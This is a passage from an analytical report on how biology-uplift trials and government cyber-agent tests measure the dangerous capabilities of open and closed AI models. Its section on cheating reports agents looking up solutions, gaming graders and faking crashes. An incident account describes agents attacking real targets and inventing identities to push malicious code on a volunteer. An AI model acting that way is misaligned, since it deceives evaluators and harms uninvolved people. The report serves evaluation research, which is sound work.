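Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were so low that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Raising that chance to 80% would have required about four times as many people. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on SecureBio's refusal test, also notes that the high failure rates in both groups weakened the trial.

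The best sign of real help is in cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy and growing. The model group's lead of 13.6 points just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the lead was 17 points and significant. This second result is weaker evidence because leaving out the people who dropped out undermines the random assignment, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Across the last four tasks, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, all except the final step of cloning.

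Because so few people had finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the same analysis, the gain for the three core tasks together was 1.3-fold, so the trial shows no sign that gains multiply over the many successive tasks of a real project. If they did, a 1.4-fold gain at each of three independent tasks would give a 2.7-fold gain overall. The mid-2025 models probably helped a little, and the trial makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely.

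### Novices at a computer

Uplift looks much larger when the task is answering questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models. On HPCT, the human pathogens exam, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models. On VCT, the virology exam, they scored 5.1% and 27.7%. With models, the novices beat the experts' average on both exams, though the experts had at most 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half.

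With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or by a factor of roughly three and a half. The paper's headline describes them as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure in almost the same words, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. In percentage points, the gain is about as large as the gain in cell culture in the laboratory trial. The odds ratio there was only about 1.8, so comparing the headline figures would make the two studies seem to disagree more than they do.

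The design is also weaker than that of the laboratory trial. Ten people without a science background answered all the exam questions. They alternated between working with and without models, and chose their next question from a shared list. This cancels out differences in ability between people, but ten people are too few for firm conclusions about novices in general. Only the 47 participants who did the programming tasks were randomly assigned to a condition, and most of them did only one task. Still, the gains are so large and appear on so many of the task sets that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

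The one task set without a gain shows how much uplift depends on what the comparison group has. On a long virology design problem, novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage, because models are good at finding the right literature. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so its scores are less reliable than the others.

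Amazon ran a larger trial, in which novices wrote attack plans that nobody carried out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested an unreleased model with 527 participants across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Some planned for six hours with a search engine, and others had the model from the start. Another group planned with the search engine and then spent four hours revising their plans with the model. At least four experts graded each plan blind.

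Amazon found no material uplift in biology. It did find some in the radiological scenario, then retrained the model and tested it again. Amazon counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. This strict definition reduces false alarms but can miss real effects, such as when a model helps people start a plan but not improve one.

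Developers' own trials have often been much smaller. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 Anthropic trial, with 8 to 10 people per group, in which Claude Opus 4 improved novices' results 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold, but record no significance test for either figure. According to Zhang and colleagues, the measured uplift was one reason Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter safeguards. In 2024, the research institute RAND found no significant uplift among 15 teams planning biological attacks, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 had at most a mild effect among 100 experts and students.

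More recent material from developers leans towards tests without novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several of OpenAI's biology evaluations of its newest model. In one, the model runs a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift for this test. In another, two experts in pandemic science tried to draw dangerous ideas out of a version without safeguards. None of the quoted evaluations is a trial with novices, though OpenAI may have run one.

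### Why a high score may bring little help

The expert who writes a biology exam question has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in technical terms. But a novice whose cells are dying has to notice what matters and describe it, and may not know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues think this difference is one reason their results fell short of what exams suggest.

Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Watching someone handle cells without contaminating them probably teaches more than reading about it. Between week 2 and week 8, participants with access to models became less confident that the models helped, while those without access became more confident that models would have helped them.

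Confident errors particularly hinder novices, who often cannot recognize them. In the cloning task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and chemicals, and the models frequently suggested wrong ones. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to request the right ones. An error that would lose one mark on an exam can waste days of work in a laboratory. Novices in the computer study also had trouble judging answers. Those with models averaged only about 45% when they reported complete certainty.

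Some of the shortfall comes from how people used the models. In the laboratory trial, one participant wrote and read 1.4 million tokens (the units of text that models process) while others used almost none, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photo. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so any benefit probably depends on how well people question the models, which a four-hour training course may not have taught.

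The computer study allows a direct comparison between a model's score and the score of a novice who uses models. On MBCT, the molecular biology exam, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with models scored 25.3%, about half as much. On HPCT, the average model scored 41.1% and novices with models scored 41.3%. Although the two exams have the same format and come from the same organization, the gap between models and novices differed greatly. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the help a novice would get by applying a standard discount to a model's exam score.

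### Why a trial can also understate the danger

Participants in the laboratory trial had at most 156 hours, and the rules forbade them to study at home. An attacker could keep trying for months. More time would have produced more successes, and so a more precise result, but not necessarily more uplift. Half the model group had succeeded at cell culture after 31 days, while the internet group took 45 days to reach that point. With a few more months, the internet group might have caught up.

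The harmless tasks left out much of what an attack requires. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. This made success easier than in a real attack, so the trial probably overstates what novices can achieve. But it also could not measure help with the missing stages, and models may be good at some of them, such as finding suppliers. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

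Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from models, since they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Amazon excluded anyone with a degree in the relevant field, reasoning that such people can already plan an attack and that safety frameworks are meant to assess whom a model newly enables. That reasoning is sound for experts, but less convincing for a recent biology graduate who has never worked with viruses. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience affected how much models helped with cell culture, but 84% of their participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale, so the trial was unlikely to detect such an effect.

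The models used in a trial are out of date by the time it is published. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025 and published in February 2026. They warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better tools built around a model.

Those tools could weaken the main reason for reassurance, which is that novices lack manual laboratory skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents on three biology tasks that also require programming, and every agent beat the median expert. In three laboratory experiments, an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequence. Someone with such a robot would need less manual skill but would still need a working laboratory, and assembling DNA is only one step of many.

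### From a closed model to an open one

Very few trials have given people an open-weight model. The laboratory trial blocked every model except those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Amazon tested its own unreleased model. Zhang and colleagues name several closed models and mention "a range of other models", but they treat access to all of them as a single condition, so their result cannot be attributed to any one model.

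The clear exception is a small trial that Reflection AI ran before it released Beam. The trial tested whether a novice planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus would get more help from an early version of Beam than from Kimi K3. It involved no laboratory work. Like Reflection AI's comparison of exam scores, the trial addresses marginal risk, not how much help Beam gives in total. Because the trial was small, it could easily have missed a real difference between the two models.

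For other open models, evaluators usually find a closed model that researchers have tested with people, check that the open model scores similarly on exams, and infer that the open model would help people a similar amount. Readers could reason the same way from OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its closed model o3. Participants could use o3 in both the laboratory trial and the computer study, but neither measured o3's effect separately from that of the other models.

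On HPCT, the closed models in the computer study averaged 41.1%, and novices who used models scored 41.3%. In Reflection AI's 2026 tests, the weakest of 13 open-weight models scored 48.3%. The usual inference is that a novice with any of these open models should now do at least as well as the novices in the study. This is plausible, but the two teams used different selections of HPCT questions, and leaked answers could have raised the open models' scores.

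The inference can fail because two models with the same exam score may differ in ways that matter to a user. About 60% of the model group in the laboratory trial uploaded images, for example of their experiments, while Reflection AI used only questions without images. An open model that cannot read images could match a closed one on those questions and still be less useful in the laboratory. Participants in the trials also had finished products that included web search and, in one case, a tool that writes research reports. Someone who downloads an open model has to set up such features or pay a company that offers them. In both cases, the inference would overestimate how much the open model helps.

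Such trials can also underestimate an open model's dangerous capabilities. The novices in the computer study used models with their safeguards on, and some models refused requests. An attacker can remove the refusals from an open model and train it further on a chosen subject. A trial of an unmodified closed model can't account for these changes. Refusals alone were probably a small factor, since 89.6% of the participants with models reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards. The laboratory trial avoided part of the problem because it used models with the safety classifiers switched off.

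Even if an open model is as helpful as a closed one, a conclusion about it can be no more precise than the trial of the closed model. If an open model matched the mid-2025 closed models in every way that matters, we could conclude from the laboratory trial only that the open model would multiply a novice's chance of completing the core tasks by between 0.24 and 2.62. That range doesn't show that the open model gives no uplift.

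If closed models helped novices in a trial, a more capable open model will probably help them at least as much, but it might also help where the weaker models made no measurable difference. This matters because open models catch up quickly. SecureBio's estimate that closed models lead by four months implies that open models matched those in the laboratory trial around the end of 2025, before Hong and colleagues had published their results.

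## Agent tests by government institutes

A hacking agent can carry out an attack by itself, whereas in biology someone still has to turn a model's advice into laboratory work. Evaluators can therefore test a hacking agent on computers they control and record how far it gets. In 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested three leading open-weight models this way: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The scores depend on how much text the agent may process, whether anyone defends the target, and what the grading program counts as a success.

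### The tests and their results

In UK AISI's shorter tests, an agent must find a "flag", a secret string hidden in a simulated system, by breaking in or by reverse-engineering a program. UK AISI compared models on 70 of these tasks, giving each model five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18 tasks, while the hardest 8 require ten or more years of experience in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier, both overall and at each of the four difficulty levels. The result at the hardest level is weak evidence because each of the eight tasks changes the score by 12.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

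The 32-step cyber range, called "The Last Ones", is a much longer test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected company database. To do this, the agent has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software. UK AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even at its release.

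The average step a model reaches is an uneven measure of its skill. The steps form a chain, so one hard step can stop a model that could do many of the later ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and UK AISI could not tell from its progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan. A single good run can also raise the average. Kimi K3 averaged step 17 over ten runs, one of which reached step 32, so the other nine averaged about step 15.

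ExploitBench tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, collected 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it. It can then earn up to 16 flags:

| Stage | Flags |
|---|---|
| Reaching the faulty code | 2 |
| Triggering the fault | 3 |
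| Controlling memory inside V8's protective sandbox | 4 |
| Learning about or controlling memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| Taking over the program and running the attacker's own code | 2 |

CAISI's score is the percentage of all available flags that a model captures, so a model gets credit for early stages even if it doesn't complete an attack. The first stage is reaching the flawed code, which Lee and Brumley consider little more than reading the patch. A model that did only this for every flaw would score 12.5%, and one that also triggered every fault would score 31%. Kimi K3 scored 32%, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it never managed to run its own code, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Those models had an average score of 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's score was therefore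 42% of theirs, or 31% if the 12.5 points for the first stage are subtracted from both. Measured by completed attacks, the figure is zero.

### Why the scores may be too low

UK AISI judges that its setup underestimates open models only slightly, but it did not measure the gap. It did no elicitation specific to those models, so it had no better-tuned version to compare. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a general-purpose agent called ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools. An attacker could spend weeks finding a scaffold that suits the model better.

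Attackers can also use several models together, and tests of one model at a time miss what they gain by doing so. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, tested open models on ten simulated break-ins with limits of 5 million and 25 million tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM 5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, but it approached the targets differently. Together, the two could find and exploit more vulnerabilities than either could alone.

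Token limits can hide far more of a model's ability. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported joint work with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills. Each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect in hours of human work. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of finishing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, that rose to 14 hours. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

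The 70-task scores, obtained with 2.5 million tokens, are therefore well below what the strongest models can do. The comparison between open and closed models seems more reliable. When UK AISI repeated it with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones, as would be expected if the lower token limit had reduced open and closed models' scores equally. Token limits are also unlikely to explain the four- and five-month lags on these tasks.

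Refusals had little effect in these tests. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained-in safeguards in place, but the model never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 turns. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's shorter tasks, usually in reverse engineering, but a few repeat attempts got around this. However, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that CAISI had written to be openly malicious, so evaluators who describe test tasks as crimes could mistake refusals for a lack of skill.

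### What counts as a token

A limit of 100 million tokens is less generous than it sounds, because an agent's model rereads the history of the run at every turn. Most providers cache this repeated text and charge very little for it. UK AISI's limits apply to total tokens, and judging by its cost figures, nearly all of these seem to be repeated text. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro lists prices of $3.48 per million tokens written and 1.45 cents per million tokens read from the cache. At those prices, 100 million tokens would cost $348 if they were all written and $1.45 if they were all read from the cache. UK AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with this model at $1.19.

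CAISI limits a weighted count instead on its own flag-finding test, CTF Archive Diamond:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose that on each turn an agent writes 1,000 tokens and its tools return 4,000. The history grows by 5,000 tokens a turn, and the model reads all of it before each new turn. Over 100 turns, the amounts are:

- output: 100 × 1,000 = 0.1 million
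- unique input from the tools: 100 × 4,000 = 0.4 million
- total input: 5,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 24.75 million

The run's raw count is about 25 million, and its weighted count is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.5, or about 0.7 million. The run therefore looks about 36 times as long by the raw count.

The table shows how many turns this agent, and one that writes 5,000 tokens a turn, could take within the institutes' limits if nothing shortens the history.

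| Limit | Agent writing 1,000 tokens a turn | Agent writing 5,000 tokens a turn |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, shorter tasks: 2.5 million, raw | 31 turns | 23 turns |
| CAISI, flag-finding tasks: 1 million, weighted | about 123 turns | about 77 turns |
| UK AISI, range: 100 million, raw | 200 turns | 149 turns |

CAISI's limit looks less than half the size of UK AISI's limit for shorter tasks, but it allows about four times as many turns. UK AISI's agents get more turns on the range than the table shows, because a tool condenses old text when the history grows too long. If the tool kept the history to 100,000 tokens, the agent would get nearly 1,000 turns.

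After the Kimi K3 assessment came out, a security practitioner complained online that the range test had stopped the model too early. The practitioner argued that Kimi K3 uses a lot of tokens and probably reached the limit well before its progress levelled off. They added that 100 million tokens by UK AISI's count equal only about 5 million in tests that don't count cached text. Someone else replied that every model gains from more tokens, so an equal limit is fair.

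Both have a point. Kimi K3's average of step 17 is a lower bound, and an attacker who can afford one run can usually afford a longer one. An equal limit also puts a wordy model at somewhat of a disadvantage. In the table, an agent that writes five times as much gets a quarter fewer turns on the range, and over a third fewer under CAISI's weighting. But a higher limit would not necessarily help Kimi K3 catch up, because UK AISI found that newer closed models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. On this range the gap would probably shrink anyway, since the leading models already average step 28.5 out of 32 and have little left to gain.

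ExploitBench partly tests the complaint because it limits turns rather than tokens, so it doesn't penalize wordy models. Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading models. Lee and Brumley also found that the earlier models they tested, including GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, failed at widely varying points rather than mostly near the 300-turn limit. A shortage of tokens may explain part of Kimi K3's result on the range, but it can't explain the whole gap with the leading models.

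Counting in money would favour the open models. For tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 against $6.12 for GLM-5.2. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI did not run the open models on the developers' own services, so the real costs may have differed. Lee and Brumley reject cost limits because such limits mix a model's ability with its provider's prices. That is a good reason to avoid them when comparing models' skill, but money is arguably the better unit for estimating risk, since an attacker's budget is in dollars.

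### Agents that cheat

An agent can also score too high by looking up the answer instead of doing the task, or by exploiting a weakness in the grading program. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, late 2025) describes a search of CAISI's old test logs for such cases. On Cybench, a set of flag-finding challenges from past competitions, some agents looked up published solutions online. On CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to use a specific flaw to cause some effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

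Hamin and Edelman found that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench. If a model passed 20% of its attempts and 4.8 percentage points of that came from cheating, almost a quarter of its successes would be false.

CAISI's detailed examples suggest that cheating could make open models appear further behind closed ones than they are. Every model CAISI names as having cheated successfully was a closed American one, such as o3, GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Open models also tried to cheat. DeepSeek's R1-0528, for instance, guessed at Cybench flags, but no model ever guessed one correctly. If closed models are better at cheating, it raises their scores more. The evidence is thin, because CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, with different sets of models on different tests.

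By July 2026, attempts to cheat were common. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it checked had tried, by searching for solutions online, attacking machines that were not part of the task or probing the test software for the answer. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. When UK AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, so an evaluator can't rely on asking them.

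UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and they know of no successful cheat in the results they have reported. Crude cheating is therefore unlikely to have inflated the scores of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, though the staff could still have missed a subtle cheat. The study included no open-weight models, so it does not show how often those models try to cheat.

ExploitBench relies more on prevention. Its grader sets the agent a new random challenge each time, and the agent passes only if its attack reads or changes the right piece of memory. Lee and Brumley also stopped agents from reading the grader's secrets from disk or faking a crash, two tricks that had worked on early versions. These measures make ExploitBench scores harder to inflate than scores from tests where any route to the flag counts.

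Internet access makes cheating easier, but without it the test is less realistic, since human attackers can look things up and download tools. UK AISI used to allow it routinely. *Incident Report* describes UK AISI's tests of seven models on two ranges in late July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went outside the task and targeted real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-task actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

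The incident also exposed two measurement problems. In some runs, an error in the instructions led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, so failure would have been poor evidence of low skill. One agent also left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used. Their runs were therefore not independent, which the usual confidence intervals assume. The incident happened just after UK AISI and CAISI had published their Kimi K3 assessment, so it does not directly undermine that result. UK AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access. Agents may do worse without that access, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

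### How realistic the targets are

The Last Ones has no defenders, so success rates on it may overstate how often an agent would succeed against a defended company. Suppose the company's defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the agent at each of the 32 steps. The agent would then get through undetected about 19% of the time (0.95 to the power of 32). A model that completes the undefended range in 10% of runs would succeed in about 2%, and one that completes it in 70% would succeed in about 14%. The 5% is invented, and real defenders would concentrate on some steps more than others, but even modest defences could cut the success rate by a factor of five.

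The range has a planted path to the database, but a real network may have no such path, or several that nobody planned. UK AISI treats its range comparisons as weaker evidence than the shorter tasks for a different reason: it has only a few ranges.

The target in ExploitBench is realistic. Lee and Brumley used ordinary release versions of V8 with all the usual protections switched on, and Google pays $10,000 for the first working attack on each flaw. The starting point is artificial, because the agent doesn't have to find the flaw, and it can also submit attempts to the grader as often as it likes. The task resembles attacking people who haven't yet installed a published patch, which is much easier than discovering an unknown flaw. The test is stricter than reality in one respect, because an attack counts only if it works in three randomized rounds in a row, whereas a criminal might accept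 one that works a third of the time.

Together, the two tests place Kimi K3 between a nuisance and a top-level threat. It can sometimes take over a small network that nobody is guarding, but in July 2026 it couldn't turn any of 41 known Chrome flaws into a complete attack. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9% on similar flaws.

### What ten runs can establish

Even with the Wilson method, which tends to give narrower intervals than the exact method, the interval for Kimi K3's true completion rate runs from 2% to 40%. The closed models' rates are just as uncertain. UK AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed the range in three of ten runs and a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, the best result was seven.

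| Model | Completed runs | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Best closed model, July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |

If Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 both had a true rate of 20%, chance alone would produce a difference of at least two completions about 39% of the time. The number of completions is therefore not a good reason to rank GPT-5.5 above Kimi K3. If Kimi K3 and the best closed model both had a true rate of 40%, a difference as large as theirs would occur only about 1% of the time, so it is probably not due to chance. The average step reached is more informative than the number of completions because failed runs also contribute to it.

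The headline result also depended partly on luck. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that UK AISI and CAISI would have reported no completions, which would have given readers a different impression of the same model. Some earlier tests on this range used five runs per model, and a model with a 10% success rate would have had a 59% chance of recording no completions in those tests.

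### How far the institutes agree

On May 1, 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. UK AISI's headline two months later was that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind. The results behind these figures differ less than the headlines do:

| Open model | Evaluator and subject | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
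| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, shorter hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, range | Below Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, shorter hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
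| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, range | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

The two institutes agree on GLM-5.2's skill at hacking, although they used mostly different tasks and different token limits. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, they measured different things. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, so hacking made up only a fifth of its result. CAISI also estimated the model's hacking score, 32% on 285 flag-finding challenges, from a subset of those challenges. UK AISI's reported lag of "four to seven months" doesn't fit DeepSeek's performance on the range. If the model did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the best models, its lag on the range must be longer than seven months.

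The choice of tests matters much more here than sampling error. CAISI scores models on a scale where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 (±28) and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, which means about 14 times the odds. If GPT-5, which came out eight months before GPT-5.5, also scores about 800, then DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind, and the best American models gained nearly 60 points a month over that period. At that rate, the error of 28 points amounts to about two weeks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was only two months behind. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any results, which is a good reason to prefer its figure to the developer's.

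CAISI reported two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2, 21.4% in its GLM-5.2 report and 24% in its later Kimi K3 assessment, so comparing scores across reports can mislead. If both have a standard error of 0.9 points, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, so a change in the setup is the more likely explanation. Kimi K3 scored 32%, 8 points above GLM-5.2's later score and nearly 11 above its earlier one. Using the earlier score would exaggerate Kimi K3's advance by about a third. The average for the best closed models also rose, from 49% for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the GLM-5.2 report to 76.2% for the leading models in the Kimi K3 assessment. That rise is more likely due to newer models than to a new setup, because GLM-5.2's score changed by only 2.6 points.

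All of these lags measure how old the closed models were when an open model matched them, and UK AISI cautions that they don't predict when open models will match today's closed models. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances in April 2026, and open models may need more or less than four to seven months to match them. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after the first closed models did, but much less reliably than the best of them, so a lag based on first success would understate how far behind it is.

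### Kimi K3 after its release

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 a few days before its weights became public. Because of how the model was hosted at the time, they could run only a small selection of tests, and CAISI placed it on its scale using ExploitBench alone. Moonshot has since released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI had planned to run its usual comparison after the release, but its list of publications, with entries up to October 26, 2026, shows only the July assessment of the model.

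Irregular has tested a copy of Kimi K3 on its own machines. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the first confirmed success by an open-weight model on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none of them, often stalling after scouting the target or gaining a first foothold. At the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model had scored zero, and closed models began to succeed only in early 2026. On FrontierCyber, which asks for original research on real software, Kimi K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

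These results, from a separate set of tasks, support the institutes' ranking. In line with the range results, Irregular attributes the closed models' lead mainly to their reliability over long operations, and less to basic knowledge of hacking. Its published summary gives no success rates, so it can't narrow the estimate of how often Kimi K3 succeeds.

By then, newer models were already making these measurements outdated. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically on hacking tasks, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and trailed only those two on ExploitBench. CyberGym mainly checks whether an agent can make a program crash, which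 corresponds to the second of ExploitBench's five stages, so its first place on CyberGym doesn't show that GLM-5.3 builds better attacks than the closed models.

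## Experiments that run the same model in different ways

UK AISI and CAISI tested each open model in only a few setups, so their scores can't show how much a different setup would have changed the result. Other researchers have measured this directly by keeping a model's weights fixed and varying something else, such as the prompt, the scaffold, the hosting company or the token budget. Any difference larger than sampling noise then comes from the setup. Most of these experiments use ordinary tests of software, mathematics and science, but evaluators run hacking and biology tests with much the same tools.

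### Prompts and scaffolds

Evaluators can run even a multiple-choice exam in different ways. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI, a research group that tests other organizations' models, compared four popular programs for running one such exam, GPQA Diamond. All four use the same 198 questions, but one program's prompt has an instruction to think step by step, while another's has only an instruction to give a final letter. The default temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, ranges from 0 to 1 across the programs.

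Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. A score near 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI saw a similar spread when it reran a single program. The experiment therefore provides no clear evidence that the prompt matters on this exam, though it could have missed an effect of a few points.

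CAISI did find that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without Z.ai's prompt. With the prompt, it averaged about 97% on the three tests, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. A drop of 7.5 points would nearly quadruple its errors, making it look clearly worse than Opus 4.8 only because it wasn't given a few lines about how to lay out an answer. CAISI doesn't explain the effect. The grading program may have failed to find some answers, in which case the lower scores would not mean that the model was worse at mathematics without the prompt.

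Agents are much more sensitive to their setup. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes reported problems in real software, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model, by up to 15. A poor scaffold can stop a model from completing a task it is capable of. Even the interface for sending requests can matter. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on the agent benchmark tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most hosts offer.

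Epoch AI concludes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Two models are weak evidence for that, but if it is true, a poor scaffold lowers open models' scores more than closed models' and makes open models look further behind than they are. With a loss of 15 points for the open model and 11 for the closed one, the gap would look 4 points too large, which adds one month to the apparent lag if closed models gain 4 points a month.

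An evaluator could look for the best scaffold for each model, but some of the gain may then come from fitting the scaffold to the test questions, and the models' scores would no longer be comparable. Epoch AI advises using one standard scaffold to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out what a model can do. CAISI used a standard scaffold, and says that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, scaffold and token budget. Its 75.3% for GLM-5.2 is therefore more useful for comparison with its own score for Opus 4.8 than with other evaluators' scores.

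### Faulty hosting

Many outside evaluators pay a hosting company to run large open models for them. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and kept everything else the same. The scores differed between hosts for every model, and Epoch AI traced many of the differences to faults:

- Some hosts returned empty answers or cut them off early. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer some GPQA questions properly, and several hosts didn't allow that many.
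- Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived at once.
- Amazon's service did not receive the setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

Epoch AI retried a failed request up to three times, then marked the question wrong. If a share e of the questions ends in an error, and the model gets a share p of the others right, then:

observed score = (1 − e)p

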